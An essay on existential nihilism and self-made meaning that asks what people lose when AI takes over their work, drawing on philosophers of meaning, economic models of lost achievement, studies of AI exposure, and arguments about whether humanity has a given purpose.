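# Nihilism, self-made meaning and the loss of purpose to machines

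## The dispute and its terms

Existential nihilism is the view that life has no meaning. It usually appears as a bleak conclusion, but it can also be a comfort. If machines come to do everything people now need one another for, one reply is that humanity never had a purpose for machines to take away, and that each person can create meaning and a sense of worth from within.

The reply that humanity never had a purpose does not obviously address what people lose when machines take over their work, as two invented examples show. A research mathematician spent eleven years on an open problem that an AI model has now solved. The mathematician still has a university post, a salary and students, but has lost the chance to settle the question, and with it the main reason for getting up early. A warehouse worker picked orders for a retailer, disliked the work, and lost the job when robots took it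 over. The worker misses the wages and perhaps a few colleagues, but not the picking.

### Three claims

The reply, together with the fear that prompts it, contains three separate claims:

1. Humanity has no given purpose, meaning an end that people have independently of their own choosing, set for example by God, by nature or by the universe.
2. A person can make meaning and worth from within (an idea many readers will know from the existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre).
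3. The loss of purpose to machines will come to everyone.

These are easy to confuse, partly because the word "purpose" changes meaning between them. If humanity has no given purpose, machines cannot take it away, so the loss they threaten must be of something else. That is probably the loss of being needed, where a person is needed if others would be worse off without their contribution. The only nurse on a night ward is needed, whatever God or nature intends. By contrast, someone who believes that God made people to love one another thinks people have a given purpose, and could still think so if machines ran every ward in the world.

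Each of the claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose that no one designed the universe, that a life gains meaning only from pursuits that are worthwhile whatever anyone thinks of them, and that AI stalls while nurses, parents and friends are still needed. Then humanity has no given purpose, but nobody can make a life meaningful just by caring about something, and not everyone loses their purpose to machines.

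In another possible scenario, God created humanity for God's own purpose but left the meaning of each person's life to depend on what that person cares about, and AI again stalls. People can then make meaning from within even though humanity has a given purpose and most people are still needed. This combination is consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life*, there is no contradiction in holding that God exists and has nothing to do with the meaning in a person's life.

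Lastly, suppose that God set people the task of feeding and healing one another, that only this task can give a life meaning or worth, and that machines come to do all of it. Everyone would then lose their purpose, and nobody could make a new one. Someone who holds this view of purpose therefore has more to fear from automation than most nihilists do.

These stories are simple, but they show that an argument for one claim is not necessarily an argument for the others. The most important step in practice is from "nobody gave us a purpose" to "so we can make our own". The premise could be true and the conclusion false, because there might be no meaning from any source.

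### Meaning, purpose and worth

The meaning of life is the purpose, if any, for which humanity as a whole exists. One possible answer is that God made us to look after the earth. Meaning in life is a value that one person's life can have to a greater or lesser degree, and it is distinct from happiness and moral goodness. Van Gogh's life is a stock example. The philosopher Daan Evers (2017) observes in *Meaning in life and the metaphysics of value* that people judge the painter's life meaningful although it held little happiness, and apparently without much thought for his morals.

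Most philosophers in the English-speaking analytic tradition now write about meaning in life rather than the meaning of life. They disagree about nearly everything that might give a life meaning, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they agree on a fair amount about the concept itself. They generally hold that meaning comes in degrees and is good for its own sake. It is also distinct from happiness, since someone plugged into a device that supplied only pleasant experiences would be happy, yet few people think such a life is even a plausible candidate for meaning. Meaning is distinct from moral goodness too, since making a scientific discovery or becoming an excellent dancer can add meaning to a life without making the person more virtuous.

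According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life*, many philosophers think a person can find meaning in life even if there is no cosmic meaning of life. But some people worry that if the universe lacks significance, their own lives lack it too, or at least lack the kind they wanted. That worry is a reason to ask whether the two kinds of meaning can be separated, but it does not show that they are the same.

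"Purpose" divides in a similar way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a purpose for the whole cosmos would probably require someone who intended it all. A person who rejects any such purpose can still organize a life around their own aims. Having an aim of one's own also differs from being needed. The retailer needed someone to pick the orders, but the warehouse worker never made picking orders an aim in life. The mathematician had both, since the problem was a chosen aim and other mathematicians wanted the answer.

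A person's sense of worth can mean self-esteem or self-respect. Self-esteem is pride in one's attainments or advantages, such as a mathematician's pride in a reputation for proving hard theorems. Self-respect is the conviction that one has a standing and rights that others must honour, whatever one has achieved. A warehouse worker who refuses to let a manager cancel a lawful break is acting on that conviction. Being outperformed by a machine bears directly on self-esteem. It is much less clear that it bears on self-respect, because a person can consistently believe that some lives contain less meaning than others and that everyone has equal moral standing.

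### What nihilists deny

Some existential nihilists deny only that there is a meaning of life. A mother who thinks humanity exists for no reason, but finds raising her children deeply meaningful, is a nihilist in this narrow sense. Broader nihilists also deny that there is meaning in life, and would say she is mistaken to think that raising her children is meaningful.

Value nihilism is the more drastic view that nothing is good or bad, so no pursuit is worth more than another. On this view, curing a child of leukaemia is no better than counting bathroom tiles. Writers sometimes conflate value nihilism with existential nihilism, and a common argument for existential nihilism does start by denying that anything has value. But another argument grants that objective values exist. If space is infinite and every part of it has some value, the world already contains an infinite amount, and nothing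 anyone does can add to the total. If a life gets its meaning by adding value to the world, then no life has meaning. Someone who accepts this argument is an existential nihilist but not a value nihilist. An obvious reply is that being the source of something good might matter even if the total stays the same.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to use nihilism as a consolation. Meaning in life is a kind of value, so if nothing has value, meaning that a person makes has no more value than meaning that God provides, and the second half of the consoling reply fails. Value nihilism implies that the mathematician has lost nothing of value, but also that there is nothing of value for the mathematician to gain. So the reply can't rely on value nihilism. It can deny that humanity has a given purpose, but it must allow that some things are worth more than others, if only to the people who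 care about them.

### Two kinds of subjectivism

Self-made meaning is meaning that a life has because of what the person living it chooses, wants or cares about. Such meaning is most clearly possible if subjectivism about meaning is true, that is, if a life is meaningful simply because the person living it has the right attitude to it. On the simplest subjectivist view, someone who cares deeply about measuring blades of grass and spends decades doing so has a meaningful life.

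Subjectivism about value holds that all values depend on the attitudes or standards of those who value. On the simplest version, "torture is wrong" means that the speaker disapproves of torture. Subjectivism differs from value nihilism because subjectivists think that things really are good or bad, and that they are so because of valuers' attitudes or standards.

Evers makes a good argument that these two subjectivisms are independent. Someone who believes that all value rests on human standards may still, by their own standards, rank raising a child above collecting bottle tops, even when the collector is blissfully content. Such a person is a subjectivist about value who rejects subjectivism about meaning. Evers draws a parallel with ethics. The philosopher J.J.C. Smart held that moral judgements express attitudes, and was also a utilitarian, who thought that the right act is the one with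 the best consequences. Evers knows of nobody in ethics who reasons that, since there are no objective moral facts, the right thing to do must be whatever satisfies the agent's desires. The same reasoning seems no better when applied to meaning.

Someone can also be a subjectivist about meaning and an objectivist about morality. They then have to say that a torturer who finds the work fulfilling leads a meaningful but immoral life.

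This rules out a popular quick argument for the consoling reply. If there are no objective values, it follows at most that the standards for a meaningful life are human ones. Those standards might be quite demanding, and they might be shared, so it does not follow that any passion will do.

### The main positions

Philosophers usually sort theories of meaning in life into a handful of positions. Supernaturalists hold that meaning depends on God or a soul, either for any meaning at all (the extreme version) or only for the greatest kind (the moderate version). Subjectivists hold that a life has meaning when the person living it gets, does or loves what they care about most. Objectivists hold that some pursuits give a life meaning and others do not, whatever the person living it thinks of them. Their usual examples of meaningful pursuits are helping others, inquiry and art; trimming one's toenails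 would not count. Defenders of the mixed view, most prominently Susan Wolf, require both a worthwhile pursuit and a person who cares about it. Nihilists hold that none of us can have what a meaningful life requires.

Supernaturalism is a claim about what meaning would require, not a belief in God, so an atheist can accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places the novelist and essayist Albert Camus more or less in this position. An atheist who accepts the extreme version must conclude that no life has any meaning. One who rejects supernaturalism cannot draw that conclusion from God's absence alone, so two people can agree that nobody designed humanity for anything, and one may despair while the other is untroubled. Extreme supernaturalism has become less popular among philosophers, partly because even religious philosophers find it hard to deny that lives like Einstein's or Picasso's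 would have been meaningful in a universe without God.

The absence of a given purpose is compatible with most views about meaning, and it does not single out the one that the consoling reply needs. If subjectivists are right, the mathematician can in principle restore the lost meaning by coming to care about something else. Objectivists hold that the mathematician can choose among worthwhile pursuits but cannot make a pursuit worthwhile by choosing it. On the mixed view, the mathematician has to care about the pursuit, but its worth does not come from the mathematician, so the resulting meaning is partly self-made.

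### Why the question has become practical

A person is technologically obsolete when a machine can do their work at least as well and more cheaply, even if they still have the job. A translator whose employer keeps her on out of loyalty, when software would produce equally good translations for a fraction of her salary, is obsolete in this sense. For a long time obsolescence affected particular trades, but recent results make it reasonable to ask how much further it will spread.

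The mathematician's situation has close counterparts in the sciences. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the AI company's announcement of its November models, reports that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. It also reports that they took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means putting it into a form that a computer can check line by line. People had proved the theorem decades earlier, so the models took over a laborious task in that case, whereas they made the discovery themselves in the black-hole work.

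The most informative figures on paid work come from the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. A human professional had already completed each project, and half of the projects had taken more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

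In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026 the top score was 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). In November Claude Fable 5.2 raised it to 41.3%, according to Anthropic's own published comparisons, which the technology analyst Dion Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. The same comparisons give about 21% for the two other leading models, so the rise beyond that level comes from a single system.

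A score of 41.3% does not mean that machines can do 41.3% of jobs, as Hinchcliffe is careful to point out. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical labour and projects that require dealing with people, so the index cannot tell us anything about picking orders in a warehouse, let alone about nursing. The automation rate also measures quality alone, while obsolescence requires the machine to be cheaper as well. (Mazeika and colleagues track cost with a separate measure: how far the price of the whole bundle of projects would fall if each one went to whoever could complete it most cheaply, human or machine.)

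Finishing a project from a written brief is also different from doing a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong tried six models, including the two that lead the general rankings, on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

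## What a machine takes away when it does your work

When a machine takes over a person's work, the person can lose several things at once, and a remedy for one loss may not help with the others. A hospital pharmacist who checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, for example, earns an income. Her work is useful because fewer patients come to harm. She makes a difference of her own, because she prevents harm that would have occurred without her. Catching a rare interaction that three doctors missed is an achievement. And she is needed, because patients would be worse off without her.

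She can lose some of these and keep others. If software takes over the checking, a pension can replace her income, and the useful output continues, since patients may be even safer than before. But neither replaces the difference she made herself or what she achieved through the work. If she took up the cello and became good at it, she would have new achievements, though nobody would need her to play. If she drove a housebound neighbour to the shops every week, the neighbour would need her, but such a short drive would not be much of an achievement.

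Making a difference and being needed are more closely related. The difference she makes is what she adds to one result, whereas people can need her for many things, at work or at home. So software could reduce the difference she makes at the hospital to almost nothing while her children need her as much as ever.

### The effect of a machine that nobody uses

In *Replaceable but Employed*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) models workers who find meaning in producing something useful and in the difference their own performance makes. A machine that can do the task reduces the second source of meaning, even if nobody uses it, but leaves the first unchanged.

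Suppose the pharmacist's checking is worth 100 a day to the hospital. If she left, the ward doctors would catch some of the errors, and their checking would be worth 30, so the difference she makes is 70. A company then develops software whose checking would be worth 90, but the hospital keeps her on and doesn't buy it. Her work is still worth 100 and the patients are just as safe as before. But if she left, the hospital could now use the software instead, so the difference she makes has dropped to 10.

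The effect on her wage depends on how much she cares. Suppose that knowing her patients are safe is worth 10 a day to her, that each point of difference is worth half a point, and that she could earn 80 elsewhere in a job that gave her no satisfaction. The hospital has to offer her wages and satisfaction that add up to 80.

| | Before the software exists | Once it exists, unused |
|---|---|---|
| Output with her | 100 | 100 |
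| Output without her | 30 | 90 |
| Her difference | 70 | 10 |
| Satisfaction from the useful result | 10 | 10 |
| Satisfaction from her difference | 35 | 5 |
| Wage needed to keep her | 35 | 65 |
| What the hospital has left | 65 | 35 |

So she becomes more expensive just as she becomes easier to replace. The hospital used to get her for a wage of 35 because the meaning she found in the job made up the rest. Now it has to cover the shortfall of 30 in money.

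It might not be willing to. Suppose the software costs 40 a day to run, which leaves the hospital with 50. That is less than the 65 it originally had with the pharmacist, so the software could not have competed with her original job. But it is more than the 35 the hospital has with her now. As Gans puts it, a machine that cannot compete with the original job can displace it.

The developer can profit from this. The hospital would get 50 a day from the software but only 35 from the pharmacist, so it would pay up to 15 a day for access. At that fee, the hospital keeps 35 and the developer gets 15, a total of 50, whereas the hospital alone used to get 65. The pharmacist has moved to the job that pays 80 and is no worse off than before, so the three together are 15 a day poorer. Gans concludes that an invention can be profitable even when it lowers welfare, and that developers have an extra reason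 to automate tasks whose meaning the machine will remove. This can lead them to automate a more meaningful, lower-paid task rather than a less meaningful one.

In this version the pharmacist loses little, because her wage adjusts fully. She would lose more under an older contract that already paid her 50 when 35 would have been enough to keep her. Economists call the extra 15 a rent. When the software appears and her satisfaction falls by 30, she can absorb the first 15 before leaving becomes the better option, so the hospital has to raise her pay only to cover the rest. Gans finds that inherited wage contracts shift the loss onto existing workers in this way, up to the amount of their rent. At workplaces that never adopt the machine, the lost meaning is an externality, a harm that the inventor causes others without compensating them.

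This model shows what follows if people care about the difference they make, but it doesn't measure how much they care. The difference falls from 70 to 10 only if the hospital could actually use the machine. If the software exists only in a laboratory, the fallback stays at 30.

The same arithmetic applies to human colleagues. A second pharmacist who could cover for her would also reduce the difference she makes, yet people with competent colleagues don't usually find that their work has lost its meaning. Perhaps they care less about the difference they make than the arithmetic implies. But a colleague who covers for her has to leave some other job undone, so the hospital still needs both of them, whereas software can cover for every pharmacist in the country at once.

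### Achievement gaps

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* that automation can cause a different loss, in which people stay in work but lose what they could have achieved there. An "achievement gap" occurs when something good happens and it is hard to find a person who deserves the credit. The term mirrors the "responsibility gap" that worries many writers on AI ethics, where a machine causes harm and it is hard to find a person to blame.

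Danaher and Nyholm judge the size of an achievement by four things: the value of what the person produces, their causal contribution to it, the effort, time or training they put in, and whether they acted voluntarily. The causal contribution has to be more than luck, so a lottery winner has not achieved a fortune by buying a ticket. Danaher and Nyholm weigh the four together and don't treat effort or free choice as strictly necessary. Mozart might have written an opera more easily than a lesser composer without achieving less, and someone forced at gunpoint to finish a marathon would still have achieved something.

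When a machine takes over a whole job, the worker loses whatever achievements the job offered. Danaher and Nyholm are more interested in people who keep their jobs and work alongside machines. In a car factory, engineers might design a car that robots build, mechanics might keep the robots running, or workers might assemble a car that an algorithm has designed. The mechanics are like a touring musician's road crew, whose work is necessary but isn't the performance. The assemblers follow orders and get little chance to use judgement or creativity. Both groups produce something less valuable than they might have.

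Automation also tends to reduce the effort a job demands, which is usually why companies buy it. An Uber driver doesn't have to look for customers or plan a route. It also breaks the causal link between a person's effort and the result, because a robot now does the work that used to connect the factory worker to the finished car. Engineers lose the least, but Danaher and Nyholm think such work is mostly available to a few people. Even designers can lose something. For example, the programmers of the Go-playing system AlphaGo did not work out its strategies, and some of its moves surprised them.

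One might object that people often have to spend the effort a machine saves them on something else. Uber drivers, for example, may work longer hours to earn a decent wage and put more energy into pleasing passengers who rate them. Danaher and Nyholm reply that extra effort adds little to an achievement if it is arbitrary or goes into something less valuable, which seems right.

Their opening example is less convincing. Lee Sedol, a South Korean Go player who had won eighteen world championships, lost 4–1 to AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019, saying that he would not be at the top even if he became the number one. But he could still have beaten other people through his own skill and with the same effort, so AlphaGo did not cut the link between his effort and those victories. Danaher and Nyholm also regard the outcomes of Go matches as largely neutral in value. On their four measures, his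 achievements in human tournaments would have been about as large as before. He lost the position of being best, which has more to do with self-esteem.

Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, distinguishes two versions of the thesis. The weak version holds that automation will remove some opportunities for achievement at work, and the strong version holds that it will leave people with fewer opportunities overall. The weak version is hard to deny, but it isn't very alarming, because people may achieve other things instead. The strong version depends on automation eliminating more jobs and tasks suited to achievement than it adds, which Scripter argues nobody has established.

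The main counterexample is medicine. Suppose software could diagnose cancer more accurately than most doctors. Specialists who spent years learning to assess skin growths would lose an achievement, and Scripter concedes that this is a real loss. But diagnosis is a means to healing people. With the software, a doctor in rural West Virginia could save patients who would otherwise die, so an achievement once confined to leading hospitals would become available to many more doctors. Scripter calls this "achievement spread". The software would also free time for surgery, explaining treatments and comforting patients. When people use the freed time for other achievements, Scripter calls it an "achievement swap". An economist told Scripter that this happened in economics when statistical software took over a great deal of difficult calculation and researchers turned to devising models, which was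 equally difficult but more enjoyable.

A doctor who saves a life with the software can still achieve something, at least in the near and middle term, because diagnosis is only one part of the job and the other parts remain hard. Scripter accepts that if a company gave ordinary people the power to cure any disease by touch, healing might be so easy that these healers would achieve very little.

That reply holds only if the other parts remain hard, and each further task that machines can do brings the doctor closer to the healer with the magic touch. It is also in tension with Gans's model. Scripter counts the rural doctor's results, which improve. But if a nurse with the same software would do nearly as well, the doctor may make less difference even as more patients survive. That may be a loss for someone who wants the help to depend on them, even though it is a gain for anyone who wants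 to help people. Scripter's case against the strong version is sound, since it only has to show that the missing premise needs an argument. Scripter acknowledges that this does not show the premise is false, because whether spread and swaps make up for the gaps is an empirical matter.

### When the loss goes beyond paid work

The losses described so far all happen at work, and a person who loses one source of meaning there might hope to find another elsewhere. Danaher's earlier article *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2016) sets aside how a society without jobs would share out its income, and argues that there are good reasons to embrace a life without work. The danger is that the technology will spread beyond the economy. If machines also do the science and solve the moral problems, a former factory worker who turns to amateur research or to relieving poverty will find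 it already done. Scripter summarizes Danaher as arguing that AI could "sever" people from the goods of knowledge and morality, leaving them mainly with art and games.

The severed link also makes it harder to try. Scripter reports Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther's argument that full automation would create "striving gaps" as well as achievement gaps. A chemist can rationally set out to find a cure only if the attempt might produce one. If a machine will find the cure next week whatever the chemist does, the chemist can still run experiments, but cannot sensibly intend to cure anyone by running them. Even people who would have failed anyway lose the point of the attempt.

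*All Play and No Work?* (2025) calls the worst version of this "existential unemployment". The article separates work that is valuable only for what it produces from work that is also valuable in itself, such as scientific and philosophical research and making art. Few people will mind if machines take over emptying bins. But if AI does research and art more efficiently than people can, human work in these fields might become pointless. With less incentive to do the work, people might stop learning how, and humanity would lose those skills. Even if people carried on, the mere existence of the AI systems could undermine the meaning and value of what they did. The article presents this as a reason, though not necessarily a decisive one, to slow AI development.

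The second of these claims resembles Gans's result about the unused machine, but it is more puzzling. If research is valuable in itself, it is unclear why it should matter that a machine does it faster, since the value of listening to music doesn't depend on being the most efficient listener. Research is probably valuable in more than one way. Someone who works out a proof comes to understand it, and they still do when a machine can work it out too. They also contribute to what humanity knows, but that part of the value is lost if the proof would have arrived anyway. How much value is left must vary from one pursuit to another, so the claim that AI would undermine it is more plausible for being the first to discover something than for coming to understand it.

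In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the extreme case, a "post-instrumental" world where nothing practical depends on people making an effort. Bostrom distinguishes this deep redundancy from shallow redundancy, in which, as the writer Chace explains in a review, there are no jobs for humans. A healthy pensioner is redundant only in the shallow sense, with no job but still having to exercise to stay fit, cook in order to eat and read to a grandchild if the child is to learn to read. In a deeply redundant world, a pill would keep the pensioner fit, and a machine would cook better meals and teach the child faster. Bostrom considers the loss of jobs a fairly superficial problem by comparison, and most of the book is about deep redundancy.

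This distinction shows the limits of a common reassurance. An essay in Life & Letters (2026), a University of Texas at Austin magazine, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggesting that hunter-gatherers might have thought life would be meaningless without hunting. People did stop hunting, and most do not feel that their lives are empty. But they went on to farm, build and nurse, and others needed them to do it. The comparison is encouraging about the loss of any particular kind of work, but it is little guide to a condition in which no one needs anyone to do anything. The essay also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks future jobs may look as "fake" to us as ours would to a subsistence farmer, yet feel very important to the people doing them. Perhaps they will, but a job can feel important to the person doing it even when nobody else would notice if it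 stopped.

### Whether AI is reaching the meaningful work first

Three studies from 2026 suggest that machines may take over more than drudgery. If they took over only drudgery, most people would have little to fear from achievement gaps. None of the studies follows workers over time to see what happens when AI arrives.

The most detailed study is by Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* They asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks they knew well, using 33 questions on topics such as creativity, freedom, relationships and whether the task was pointless. They then extended the ratings to 10,131 tasks across 512 occupations by having a language model, GPT-4o, answer as a worker would. They measured exposure to AI with an index that matches AI patents to tasks, and counted a task as exposed if it scored above the 75th percentile. Their main comparison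 was between 3,179 exposed tasks and 2,349 less exposed ones, all done mainly on a computer.

The two groups of tasks differed on seven of the 33 questions. Exposed tasks scored higher for novelty and creativity, happiness, and freedom in how to do the work. Less exposed tasks scored higher for emotional awareness, in-person contact, building relationships and social connection. A typical exposed task is an art director sketching a basic layout, and a typical less exposed one is a counsellor helping a student through complicated academic and personal problems. Ranjit and colleagues conclude that the central risk is "mass demoralization" rather than mass unemployment.

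That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The differences are small on average, though larger in some sectors, and a gap of only a tenth of a point on a five-point scale was enough to count. Most of the ratings come from the language model. When Ranjit and colleagues repeated the analysis with human ratings alone, they found six of the seven differences again but not the one for creativity, which is half of the headline claim. Workers also answered direct questions about whether a task felt meaningful or worthwhile and whether it gave a sense of accomplishment, but neither question is among the seven on which the groups differed. A task counts as exposed if AI could perform it or substantially speed it up, so an exposed task may become more satisfying if AI removes its tedious parts.

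*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares survey scores for satisfaction and meaning in 417 occupations with two estimates of how far machines could take over the work. With estimates from 2013, the more automatable jobs were less satisfying and less meaningful, as one might expect when automation meant mostly repetitive tasks. With estimates from 2023, which take account of language models, the relationship weakens or even reverses. The change is suggestive, but some of it may come from the different measures used. The 2013 figures are probabilities that computers could take over an occupation, while the 2023 figures concern the share of its tasks that language models could greatly speed up.

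O'Neill and colleagues name teachers and therapists among the professions under threat. This can be consistent with the finding that tasks involving relationships and emotional awareness are less exposed, because these professions also involve other tasks. A therapist writes notes, reads research and fills in forms, and software could do much of this without conducting a session. A job's overall exposure doesn't tell us whether the tasks at risk are the ones that make the job meaningful.

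*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) examines whether AI is reaching the jobs that people might be glad to give up. Across 754 occupations, those more exposed to AI tend to be less dull, dirty and dangerous. The association shrinks when the analysis controls for physical demands and other features of the occupations. It then cannot be distinguished from zero for exposure to language models, but it remains for a broader index of AI exposure. Current AI therefore does not seem to be mainly affecting the worst jobs, perhaps because many of them are physical. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* rightly adds that occupation-level data cannot show whether AI has relieved anyone of unpleasant work. Showing that would require tracing a particular use of AI to a condition that workers wanted changed.

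These results make it unsafe to assume that AI will take the drudgery and leave the good parts of work. They are much weaker evidence that it is taking the good parts first. Gans offers one reason it might, which is that developers can profit from the meaning they remove, but none of the three studies tests that explanation.

### The two cases

The mathematician still has an income, and the useful output is better than it was, because everyone now has a proof that they might otherwise have waited decades for. But the mathematician no longer makes a difference to that result. The pharmacist could at least go on adding 10 a day, whereas the mathematician can no longer be the first to solve the problem. Finding another proof, perhaps a more illuminating one, would still be an achievement, though probably a smaller one than settling the question. Any partial results from the eleven years also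 remain achievements. The model took away an achievement that the mathematician did not yet have and might never have had.

A human rival could have done the same. Mathematicians have always run the risk that someone else would publish first, and those who lost the race were often bitterly disappointed, but they could work on another problem with a reasonable chance of solving it. This mathematician has to wonder whether a model will solve the next problem too, and the one after that. If so, the loss is a striving gap as well as an achievement gap, and it extends from one theorem to every attempt to prove new ones. This is close to what *All Play and No Work?* means by existential unemployment, even though the mathematician still has a job. It is not deep redundancy, because students still need teaching. A higher salary would not remedy the loss, and a new open problem would help only if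 the mathematician had some hope of solving it first or came to care about something other than being first.

The warehouse worker has lost an income, and the customers still get their parcels. The retailer could have found another picker within days, so the worker probably made little difference to those deliveries and had little of that difference to lose when robots took over the job.

It is less clear whether the worker has lost any achievements. Danaher and Nyholm give the example of an Amazon warehouse worker whose work is less valuable because an algorithm plans the route and the worker follows it, not daring to improvise. Scripter doubts that choosing a route between shelves was ever much of an achievement by Danaher and Nyholm's own four measures, and thinks the real harm is a loss of autonomy, made worse by surveillance and discipline. Scripter seems right about this case, which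 means that the software that gave the orders may have harmed the worker's autonomy more than the robots that ended the job, since the orders ended with it.

The remaining losses are the colleagues and the money. Danaher and Nyholm say that a sense of community, as well as achievement, can make work meaningful, and the worker might find community again in another job or a club. The money matters more. If the worker was supporting children, the wages paid the rent and may also have been a way of being needed. A payment from the state could cover the rent, but the children would no longer depend on the worker's efforts for it. They would still depend on the worker for much else, though, and someone who never liked picking orders may not mind where the rent comes from. This worker first needs an income, and advice about creating meaning from within would mostly not help.

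## Did humanity ever have a given purpose?

Almost nobody in medieval Europe needed to ask what people were for, because Christianity provided an answer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinkers of the period mostly asked about details, such as the exact nature of the highest good or what God intended for them in particular. That confidence faded in the early modern period, a change usually attributed to the scientific revolution, the Protestant Reformation and voyages to places where people had quite different ideas. The phrase "the meaning of life" first appeared in English in 1834.

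A belief about humanity's purpose can be true even after people stop taking it for granted, so anyone who says humanity never had a purpose needs an argument.

### Sartre's paper-knife

Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, compares human beings with a paper-knife. An artisan who makes one already has an idea of how to make it and what it is for, so the knife's "essence" comes before its existence. People who believe in a creator usually think of God as such an artisan, who had an idea of humanity before making any humans. Sartre complains that the atheists of the eighteenth century dropped God but kept the idea of a human nature that everyone shares. He thinks that if nobody had an idea of human beings in advance, they exist first and define themselves afterwards.

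As an argument against a given purpose, this comes to:

1. A thing has a given purpose only if someone had an idea of it, and of its use, before it existed.
2. Only God could have had such an idea of human beings.
3. God does not exist.
4. So human beings have no given purpose.

The conclusion follows, but Sartre simply assumes the third premise, so the argument gives a theist no reason to change their mind. An atheist might reject the first premise, because hearts have the function of pumping blood and atheists don't think anyone designed them.

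Sartre also draws a stronger conclusion, that there is no human nature because there is no God to conceive of it. This is a mistake. Gold atoms had 79 protons long before anyone had an idea of gold, and human beings could also have a nature that nobody thought up. Whether such a nature could include a purpose is a further question.

Sartre calls God's absence "extremely embarrassing" rather than comforting, because it leaves people to rely only on values they choose.

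### Undirected evolution

The theory of evolution explains how living things could look designed if nobody designed them, which Sartre does not. Variants that leave more offspring become more common, and over many generations this produces eyes, wings and brains. The process has no foresight. If it produced human beings, the argument goes, then nobody intended them to exist, and without an intention there is no purpose. The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig agrees that humanity would have no purpose if there were no God. In a passage quoted in Thaddeus Metz's *God, Soul and the Meaning of Life* (2019), he writes that humanity would be "a blind product of matter plus time plus chance".

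The fact that natural selection has no aims does not show that nobody intended humans to exist. Yeast has no aims either, but a brewer uses it to make beer. God could have chosen the laws of nature because they would eventually lead to intelligent creatures, and biology could not rule this out. Evolution does remove a reason to believe in a designer, since we no longer need one to explain the eye. That matters a great deal to the case for God, but the argument from evolution against a given purpose still needs atheism as a separate premise.

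We exist because our ancestors reproduced, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to do the same. Some people look to evolution for a purpose and say that humans exist to pass on their genes, but this wrongly implies that a childless nun has failed at her purpose.

Craig argues that if nobody intended humanity to exist, the human race has no more purpose than a species of insect, and our lives are absurd. The philosopher Brooke Alan Trisel replies that nobody who wonders whether Einstein's life was meaningful asks whether his parents planned to have him. Perhaps it matters just as little whether humanity was planned. Metz adds that if being created for a purpose were enough to make humanity's existence meaningful, what humanity went on to do would make no difference. Both replies seem good, but neither is evidence that humanity was given a purpose.

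Evolution may even count against the bleakest kind of atheism. Metz suggests that if natural selection shaped our judgements about meaning, they probably arose because they helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. Standards that nothing in the physical world could meet are unlikely to have done that. So an atheist has some reason to doubt that meaning requires God. (This is only a sketch of an argument, as Metz says, and it may show more about where our standards came from than about whether they are correct.)

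### A purpose from God

In *Could God's purpose be the source of life's meaning?*, Metz (2000) calls the traditional religious view "purpose theory". It holds that a life is meaningful insofar as the person fulfils a purpose God has assigned. Like other forms of supernaturalism, it can be extreme (no meaning without God) or moderate (no great meaning without God).

The usual argument for the extreme version is that meaning is a higher value than pleasure or satisfied desire, which other animals also have, and that only a perfect being could be the source of higher values. Critics object that the content of a purpose matters, not who assigned it. Robert Nozick and Thomas Nagel imagined that humans might exist to be food for travellers from another galaxy. Even if God had created us for that, being eaten would not make our lives meaningful.

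Defenders reply that a perfectly good God would never assign such a purpose. They add that God's nature makes good purposes good, so their content can't be separated from their source. *God, Soul and the Meaning of Life* answers with the example of health. Someone in a manic episode may feel marvellous and still be ill, so health is more than pleasure or getting what one wants. Yet biologists and psychologists can say what health consists of without mentioning God. If one objective value can exist in a purely physical world, others might too. Not everyone accepts this, and the disagreement depends on wider disputes about what objective values are.

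The extreme version is compatible with atheists leading meaningful lives. As Craig points out in *why depress people*, a reply to a reader's letter, it says that meaning depends on whether God exists, not on whether anyone believes he does. Craig thinks atheists' lives are full of meaning because God exists, whether they know it or not. But this doesn't remove the difficulty that Einstein's life seems meaningful even if we suppose there is no God.

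Metz has a different objection. If God is the only possible source of meaning, God must have some quality that nothing else could have. Having a grand plan doesn't qualify, because a civilization that could travel near the speed of light could have one too. The best candidates are being outside time, never changing, having no parts and being infinite. But it is hard to see how a timeless and changeless being could set a goal and wait for people to reach it. So the best reason to think that meaning depends on God is also a reason to think that it doesn't come from fulfilling God's purpose. Metz was not sure that this objection is sound, and Jason Poettcker argues in *Defending the Purpose Theory of Meaning in Life* that it fails. A theist could also say that God exists in time, but would then need another explanation of why only God could make a life meaningful.

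The moderate version is easier to defend, because it allows that Einstein's life would have been meaningful even without God. Its defenders say that a part in God's plan would give a life cosmic significance, or that God would remember it favourably for ever. According to Metz, in *Comparing the Meaningfulness of Finite and Infinite Lives*, Craig can be read as offering another argument, that people would be held to account for how they treated others only if they had souls and God existed. This accountability would make the significance of their choices eternal.

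The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the reply that if pleasing God would add greatly to the meaning of a life, displeasing God would presumably take away just as much. This gives reason to doubt that a universe with God would contain more meaning overall. But it doesn't refute the moderate view, since the most meaningful lives might still be possible only in such a universe.

Neither version is evidence that God exists, so showing that God gave humanity a purpose also requires an argument that God exists.

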